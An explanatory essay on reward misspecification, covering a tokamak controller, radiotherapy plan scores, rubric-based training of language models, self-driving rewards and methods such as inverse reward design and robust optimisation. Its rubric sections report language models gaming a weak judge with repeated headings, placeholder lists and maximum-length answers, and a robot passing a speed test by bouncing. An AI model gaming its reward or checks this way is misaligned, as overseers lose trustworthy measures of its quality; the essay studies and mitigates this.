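The third case comes from the tokamak project of Degrave and colleagues, whose published controllers used banded quality measures. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, recalls that the first controller to hold a plasma stable for two seconds used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would break the tokamak. The team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it successfully. Riedmiller doesn't list the terms of that early reward, but the fault he describes is a missing specification, and adjusting the breakpoints for the plasma's shape or current would not have fixed it.

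### Do physicians choose the plan with the higher score?

Radiotherapy offers a different kind of test, because physicians can compare two plans for the same patient without knowing who or what made them. Two Italian studies did this and also computed an overall score for each plan. Both used the score only to evaluate the plans, not to train a system.

Trivellato, Caricato and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive dosimetric and clinical evaluation of lexicographic optimization-based planning for cervical cancer*, compared manual plans for 20 patients with plans from software that works down a list of priorities. Their score combines target coverage, organ sparing, accuracy of delivery and complexity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has something like tolerance bands. For example, a plan gets no points for its hottest region if the dose there exceeds 107 per cent of the prescription,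 and more points the further the dose stays below that.

The median score was 0.69 for the manual plans and 0.73 for the automated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two senior oncologists, choosing independently, showed a much clearer preference, picking the automated plan for 75 and 80 per cent of the 20 patients. Someone tossing a coin for each patient would have about a 2 per cent chance of picking 15 or more automated plans. The choices went in the same direction as the scores, but a reader who saw only the scores would have expected the oncologists to pick each kind of plan about equally often.

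Part of the difference may arise because the oncologists saw the doses and clinical objectives, while half of the score's components concern delivery and complexity.

When the oncologists preferred a manual plan, it usually spared the organs slightly better and covered the target less completely. The score puts such plans at a disadvantage because it squares its four parts, averages the squares and takes the root, which favours extremes. For example, parts of 1.0 and 0.4 give 0.76, while two parts of 0.7 give 0.70. Training an optimiser on this score could therefore favour plans with perfect coverage that do worse on something else. One of Trivellato's coauthors works for Elekta, the company that makes the software.

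In the other study, the score matched the physicians' judgements more closely. *Template-based automation of treatment planning in advanced radiotherapy* (Cilla, Ianiro and colleagues, 2020) compared manual and automated plans for 36 patients with head and neck, prostate or endometrial cancer. Each plan's overall score was its distance from a perfect result on three measures: how tightly the dose fits the target, how well it covers the target and how well it spares the organs. The automated plan scored better for 35 of the 36 patients. One oncologist rated it equal to or better than the manual plan in 97 per cent of cases, and a second did so in 94 per cent.

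These results are encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. The percentages include ties, and because nearly every comparison went the same way, they can't show whether the physicians would have followed the score in difficult cases. Cilla and colleagues point out that two plans can have the same score but different strengths, and that a clinician would then have to decide which one helps the patient more. Neither study shows how reliable the score would remain if an optimiser searched for whatever raised it.

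### Rubrics as rewards for language models

Developers now train language models with rubrics, which closely resemble the weighted specification list. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for the answer to one question, such as whether advice about chest pain tells the patient to call an ambulance. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and third criteria, it scores 0.7. Rubrics have no tolerance bands, because each criterion is a sharp cutoff.

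In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on program-generated medical and scientific rubrics, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the models on new questions, and both the cheap judge and a much stronger one graded the answers. Physicians had written the rubrics for the medical test.

In the largest model's medical run, the weaker and stronger judges' scores both rose at first, so the training was producing better answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length.

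Since both judges applied the same criteria, this gap comes from the cheap judge's mistakes, not from anything missing in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A bias that raises every score equally is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. Bias causes problems when it raises some answers' scores more than others and training moves towards those answers.

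Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question. Suppose two answers are each 6 points ahead of the average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six small ones. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both answers keep a lead of 3 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second's usually stays between 2 and 4. The model should therefore be slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

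With half the criteria left out, the largest model's science score still fell after its peak, but to about 53 per cent instead of 46. On the medical questions, its average over the last 200 steps was 30.1 per cent instead of 28.2. Peak scores hardly changed, so stopping the ordinary training near its peak would have worked about as well, though this would have required paying for the stronger judge. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than no remedy, with an average of 27.0 per cent. *RubricArmor* (2026) adds that remedies applied during training do not repair defects in the rubric itself.

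*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the judge's faults from the rubric's. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, on medical or scientific questions and with a weak or strong judge. Three leading language models then checked the grading. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share, by weight, all three checkers rejected.

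With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. The most common, about a third of them, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

The model trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench, a physician-written test that Yang and colleagues had used in a smaller, harder version. That model's score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and later lost a quarter of its gain, but it still finished above its score before training.

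A strong judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the model's answers from before and after the medical training that used the strong judge. The checkers preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

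The likely reason is how the rubrics are weighted. About 90 per cent of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9 per cent depends on whether claims are true or on leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. The grower whose table didn't mention light had the same difficulty.

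This also weakens the encouraging result on HealthBench, which is itself a rubric with 76 per cent of its weight on things to include. When the checkers compared answers to HealthBench questions without the rubric, they again preferred the original model.

The negative result is also limited, because the checkers are language models too and each setting had only one training run. The checkers agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that comparison covered single criteria, while the finding against the trained model rests on judgements of whole answers. A blind comparison of whole answers by physicians, as in the radiotherapy studies, would be a stronger test.

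## How can a mismatch be found and reduced?

A designer can test a reward before training anything, whereas physicians can compare treatment plans only after somebody has made them. The test in Knox's lecture slides uses only the reward's formula to check whether it ranks two outcomes as people would.

### Comparing imagined outcomes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They examined ten rewards closely, usually after writing to the researchers who had designed them. For nine, they could estimate the returns of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher return.

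One of these rewards gives a point for every metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the drive that ends in a crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. Wrecking the car subtracts only 0.00002 points, as much as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

The growth chamber's reward fails the same test. Suppose the seedlings survive under the old thermostat, whose run of 20 mediocre days scores −76, as in the first example. A new controller keeps everything inside the bands for 19 days but lets the chamber get 12 °C too cold on the other day. This kills the seedlings, but the run scores −5, which is higher than the old thermostat's score.

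### Comparing gambles

Two of the nine driving rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk those two would accept. They took a bad outcome, a safe one and a good one, and looked for the gamble between bad and good that the reward values exactly as much as the safe outcome. If *p* is the chance of the good outcome, then

safe return = *p* × good return + (1 − *p*) × bad return

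The value of *p* that solves this equation is the indifference point. At any higher chance of success, the gamble has the higher expected reward, and the designer can ask people whether they would prefer it too.

One of the two rewards comes from a system that drives through crowds. A successful trip scores about −31, waiting until time runs out scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (The appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, which omits the car's speed, but its later figures match the full formula.) The indifference point is a success rate of 0.962, so driving has a higher expected score than waiting unless more than 3.8 per cent of trips end in a crash.

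To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of a trip in kilometres

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip before the crash. With trips of 40 metres, the result is 1.02 kilometres per collision. The other reward, for crossing an intersection, gives 0.11 kilometres. Even under the more cautious reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does.

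The estimates depend on guesses about trip lengths and speeds, but a gap of that size would remain under different guesses. Researchers also had a reason to be lenient, because a car that is still learning crashes often and can learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing a realistic penalty as the true one, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it towards that value.

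For the chamber, the safe outcome can be the thermostat's run, which scores −76, and the good outcome a perfect run, which scores 0. The bad outcome can be a run that is too cold on all 20 days but keeps humidity and energy inside their bands, which scores −100. The new controller then has the same expected reward as the thermostat if it ruins 76 trays in 100. Using the lowest possible score, −200, for the bad outcome only reduces that failure rate to 38 per cent.

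The designer can also use the equation to set a penalty. If the grower would accept at most one ruined tray in 100 in exchange for perfect conditions in the rest, a ruined run has to score −7,600. That requires a separate penalty of about 7,500 points for a ruined tray.

Designers can also check such numbers by converting them to money. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every part of a driving reward in one currency, so that the designer needs no weights. Some of the conversions already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. In the chamber, a kWh between the breakpoints subtracts 0.3 points. If a kWh costs 30 cents, a point is worth a dollar, and a score of −7,600 for losing a tray values that loss at 7,600 dollars. A grower who sells trays for 500 dollars has given two conflicting answers, and the designer should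 ask about both again.

Once training has started, the designer can make the comparison using real behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run with an undesirable pattern, changing only that pattern, and calculating the return for both versions. On mild days, a dark chamber scores 0 for the whole run. The same run with full lighting uses 12 kWh a day and scores −12, so the reward favours keeping the chamber dark. Before training, somebody would have had to think of a dark chamber to make this comparison.

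### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox try to make such omissions less likely by changing how designers write the list. The designer first writes down every objective that comes to mind and asks why each one matters, then asks why each answer matters. "Avoid traffic" leads to "minimise time", and "avoid tolls" to "minimise cost". A grower who asks why temperature matters will arrive at healthy seedlings, and thinking about what seedlings need makes light much easier to remember. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective.

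This usually produces more measurements than the reward needs. Shi and Knox choose among them using a diagram of causes and effects. A measurement counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if it has direct causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. A standard algorithm then finds the lowest-cost selection that covers everything the designer cares about.

In the chamber, growth depends on temperature, humidity and light. If weighing the seedlings every day takes 10 units of effort and each sensor takes 1, the algorithm chooses the three sensors. If the diagram leaves out light, the algorithm chooses only the temperature and humidity sensors, and darkness again has no effect on the reward. The method assumes the designer already knows the causes.

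Rewarding the causes of growth instead of growth itself also goes against the advice to reward results and not the means of achieving them, which Knox and colleagues take from two standard textbooks. At least 13 of the 19 driving publications they surveyed broke this rule, for example by penalising lane changes, which a careful driver sometimes needs to make. A weighted sum of temperature, humidity and light won't necessarily rank runs by growth, even though the three may together determine it.

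In the last step, the expert fits the weights by answering "would you rather" questions. Suppose the grower must choose between a day at the outer temperature breakpoint and a high-energy day, at the outer energy breakpoint, with everything else perfect. Choosing the high-energy day means that temperature deserves more than half of the two weights' total. The next question compares the same high-energy day with a day that is 1 °C off, a third of the way across the band. If the grower now prefers the 1 °C day, temperature's share is below three quarters. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten questions fix the share to within a thousandth.

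The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, and only with the logarithm of the precision. The answers are used to fit only the weights, so the breakpoints and the shapes of the curves have to be set beforehand.

The procedure saves questions by never asking the same one twice, so it cannot detect a wrong answer. Shi and Knox present it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, but people do contradict themselves, as the oncologist who scored the same treatment plans twice often did. If the grower gets the first question wrong, the method rules out every share above one half. Even if all the later answers are correct, it then settles on one half, when the right share is five eighths. Repeating a few questions would reveal the problem with little extra effort. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how people would cope with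 the full procedure.

### Asking about runs that never happened

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a closely related method, EARS, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. EARS is designed to learn a reward from comparisons without first running a system that might be slow, expensive or dangerous. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task, and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and write a handful of measurable features, each with a plausible range.

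The program then generates outcomes by picking values within those ranges. It chooses the pair on which the rewards still consistent with earlier answers disagree most, and asks for a preference between the two. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to keep the choice manageable.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, with two intended rewards for each. They ranked 500 simulated runs by the learned reward and by the intended reward, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. In the most practical version, a language model answered the questions after reading the kind of description of the objectives that a careful person could write. For the insulin reward that prioritises health, the correlation was 0.85. When a language model instead wrote the reward directly from the same description, the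 correlation was 0.27. A far more detailed description didn't help the direct approach, and the correlation was 0.21.

EARS did better in nearly all of these comparisons. An exception was the traffic reward that balances speed against safe distances, where EARS scored close to 0 and direct writing scored 0.27.

The 500 runs came from systems in training on the intended reward, so they probably include few of the tricks that a system trained on the learned reward would discover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train any policies on their learned rewards. In a second set of tests, the researchers used the intended reward to answer the questions and translated that reward into the invented features using the same 500 runs, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would in practice. These tests also used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, more than most experts would be willing to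 answer. No people took part, and it's unclear whether a grower could judge an imagined day that the chamber could never produce.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

All of these methods end with a reward that the system then takes at face value. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the system treats the stated reward as a clue to the intended one. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, give its central assumption as a formula:

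probability of choosing a stated reward ∝ exp(*β* × intended reward of the resulting behaviour in the tested settings)

Designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind, and *β* represents how reliably they do so. The system uses this tendency to infer the intended reward from the written one. It considers many possible intended rewards and assigns higher probability to those under which the written reward would have worked well in the tests.

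Suppose the designer tested the chamber's reward with the lamps on a separate timer. The lamps ran the same way in every test, so the tests can't distinguish a possible intended reward that includes light from one that doesn't. If the two started out equally likely, they stay equally likely. Full lighting loses 12 points per run on mild days, so a controller that maximises the average of the two rewards keeps the lamps on if darkness would lose more than 24 points under the reward that includes light. This works only if light is already on the controller's list of possible concerns, because inverse reward design can treat a weight as uncertain but can't add a missing specification.

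A method by He and Dragan goes further by computing which new situation would reveal the most about the intended reward. It shows that situation to the designer and requests a reward that works there too. In the chamber, it might propose the cold snap in which switching the heater off scored higher than running it. The candidate rewards would favor different actions there, so the designer would discover the problem before it harmed any seedlings.

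They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or the most crowded ones. Then 14 robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The experts' rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the system chose the situations.

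Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the current reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules that He and Dragan used for scoring, so a search for broken rules would have missed those situations.

The method needs a simulator that can produce the situations the system will meet later. It must also solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and candidate situation. That was feasible for a simple car, but He and Dragan say repeating full reinforcement learning so many times would be intractable.

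### Constraints in place of weights

A designer can also keep the same specifications but change how training uses them. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes constrained optimisation as a more direct and intuitive way to specify behaviour. The system maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. For the chamber, the designer could minimise energy use while allowing the temperature error to exceed 0.5 °C on at most 5 per cent of days.

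This removes the exchange rate between temperature and electricity. Under the weighted reward, the controller's aim depended on how much electricity a degree of warmth takes. With the same daily variation as before, a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the constraint leads to the same aim every time:

| Energy per degree of warmth | Aim with a weight of 5 | Days outside the band | Aim with the constraint | Days outside the band | Weight that would give the same aim |
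|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kWh | 0.32 °C too cold | 18% | 0.17 °C too cold | 5% | 18 |
| 5.6 kWh | 0.50 °C too cold | 50% | 0.17 °C too cold | 5% | 50 |
| 10 kWh | 0.76 °C too cold | 90% | 0.17 °C too cold | 5% | 90 |

Training algorithms often find the weight in the last column automatically. They raise it while the system breaks the limit and lower it when the system is well within the limit, so the designer no longer has to guess how the equipment will respond to a weight.

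The designer still has to supply the limits, and each one is an expert's tolerance. Here the grower has to provide both the 0.5 °C and the 5 per cent, and it is still uncertain where such numbers come from and how well experts agree on them. An error in a limit may also do more damage than before, because no other specification can now outweigh that limit. During a cold snap, the chamber may be unable to meet the limit, and the automatic weight then keeps rising until energy use hardly matters.

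A limit on how often something happens doesn't restrict how bad it is. Under a five per cent limit, a controller could let the chamber freeze on one day of every 20-day run and still comply.

He and Dragan kept hard limits out of their rewards for a different reason, which is that designers can't easily list every exception in advance. For example, slamming on the brakes is uncomfortable, but it is the right thing to do on seeing an accident.

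Constraints don't supply a missing specification either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) points out that a system can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture the real goal. The dark chamber, for example, satisfies both limits. Singha's remedy is to reduce the reward wherever several value estimates, or several people's ratings, disagree. This relies on rewards being most wrong where people disagree most, which fits the case of two growers whose outer breakpoints are 0.65 °C apart, but not the case where both forgot to mention light.

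### Limits taken from expert behaviour

If experts can't state their limits reliably, a designer might infer the limits from what they do. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated four-legged robot in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*. Language models proposed requirements without numbers, such as "the body never tilts more than some maximum angle". The researchers then set each number using 50 recorded expert runs per speed range. They took the maximum for an error from the upper end of the errors in those runs, and the minimum height from the lower end of the heights.

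A filter then removed any requirement that the experts broke more than half the time. This guards against requirements from a language model that sound sensible but are too strict. The training reward grows with the margin by which the robot meets the remaining requirements, and the designer still chooses weights for safety, speed and gait.

In the chamber example, records from good growers would show that the lamps were always on. If the language model proposed a minimum amount of light, the records would supply the number and the requirement would pass the filter. Experts' behaviour can thus reveal requirements that they forget to mention. But the temperature ceiling would again reflect the limits of the growers' heaters.

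The filter may also be weaker than it sounds. If a ceiling is set at the 95th percentile of the expert data, the experts stay below it 95 per cent of the time by construction, so the filter would mostly catch requirements that combine several conditions or must hold for a long time.

Atasever and colleagues tested nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. When the requirements prescribed a gait for each speed, the robot trained on one model's proposed requirements stayed upright and kept to the right speed in all nine tests, but it used the prescribed gait in only four. Requirements written by people produced the right speed and gait in all nine. A robot trained on reward code that a language model had written directly fell in every run at 1.9 metres per second and above. Without prescribed gaits, the directly written reward succeeded at every speed, while the model's proposed requirements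 failed from 1.6 metres per second. Atasever and colleagues didn't train a robot without the filter, so the filter's separate effect is unknown.

One of the successful robots also revealed a fault in the test. The test counted a run as a success if the robot's average speed was within 15 per cent of the commanded speed. At 0.3 metres per second, this robot met the tolerance in every run while bouncing up and down with rapid, unnatural leg movements.

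### Training for the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) accept that the stated reward is wrong in unknown ways. They assume only that it has some correlation *r* with the intended reward when a known reference policy, such as the old thermostat, is in control. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever reward with that correlation gives it the lowest score.

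They derive a formula for that worst case. If the assumption holds, a new policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*d* − *g*²)

Here *g* is the gain in stated reward, in units of how much that reward normally varies, and *d* measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. *d* is the average of (*r* − 1)² over the old policy's situations, where *r* is the new frequency of each kind of situation divided by its old frequency. The answer is in units of how much the intended reward normally varies.

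Suppose *r* is 0.7, and half of the thermostat's days score one unit above average and half score one unit below. Independently of the score, the lamps run for a long time on half the days and a short time on the other half. A controller that produces only high-scoring days and leaves the lighting pattern unchanged has *g* = 1 and *d* = 1, which guarantees an improvement of 0.7. One that produces only high-scoring days with short lighting also has *g* = 1, but its *d* is 3, so its guarantee is 0.7 − 0.71 × 1.41, or about −0.3. Training therefore favors the controller that leaves the lighting unchanged, although the stated reward doesn't include light.

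The worst case can be too pessimistic, so Liu and colleagues also offer a version for designers who know which features matter but not their weights. If the intended reward were a weighted sum of the stated reward and hours of light, the worst case for the second controller would be about 0 instead of −0.3. This version loses its advantage when the intended reward contains features the designer didn't list.

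In simulations of traffic, pandemics, insulin dosing, tomato watering and language-model training, the new method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that simply penalises departures from the reference policy. This is to be expected, since the new method trains for the worst case. Its results on the intended rewards were competitive.

The guarantee covers only situations that occur under the reference policy. If the thermostat never ran with the lamps off, in theory the penalty for darkness is infinite. In practice, a neural network estimates how often each situation occurs and can miss rare ones. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly kept policies out of unfamiliar situations more often.

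They know of no principled way to choose *r*. In each simulation, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The grower could estimate *r* by rating a sample of days run by the thermostat and comparing the ratings with the stated reward. But if the lamps ran normally on all of those days, the ratings would contain no information about light, and a high correlation could make the designer overconfident in the reward.
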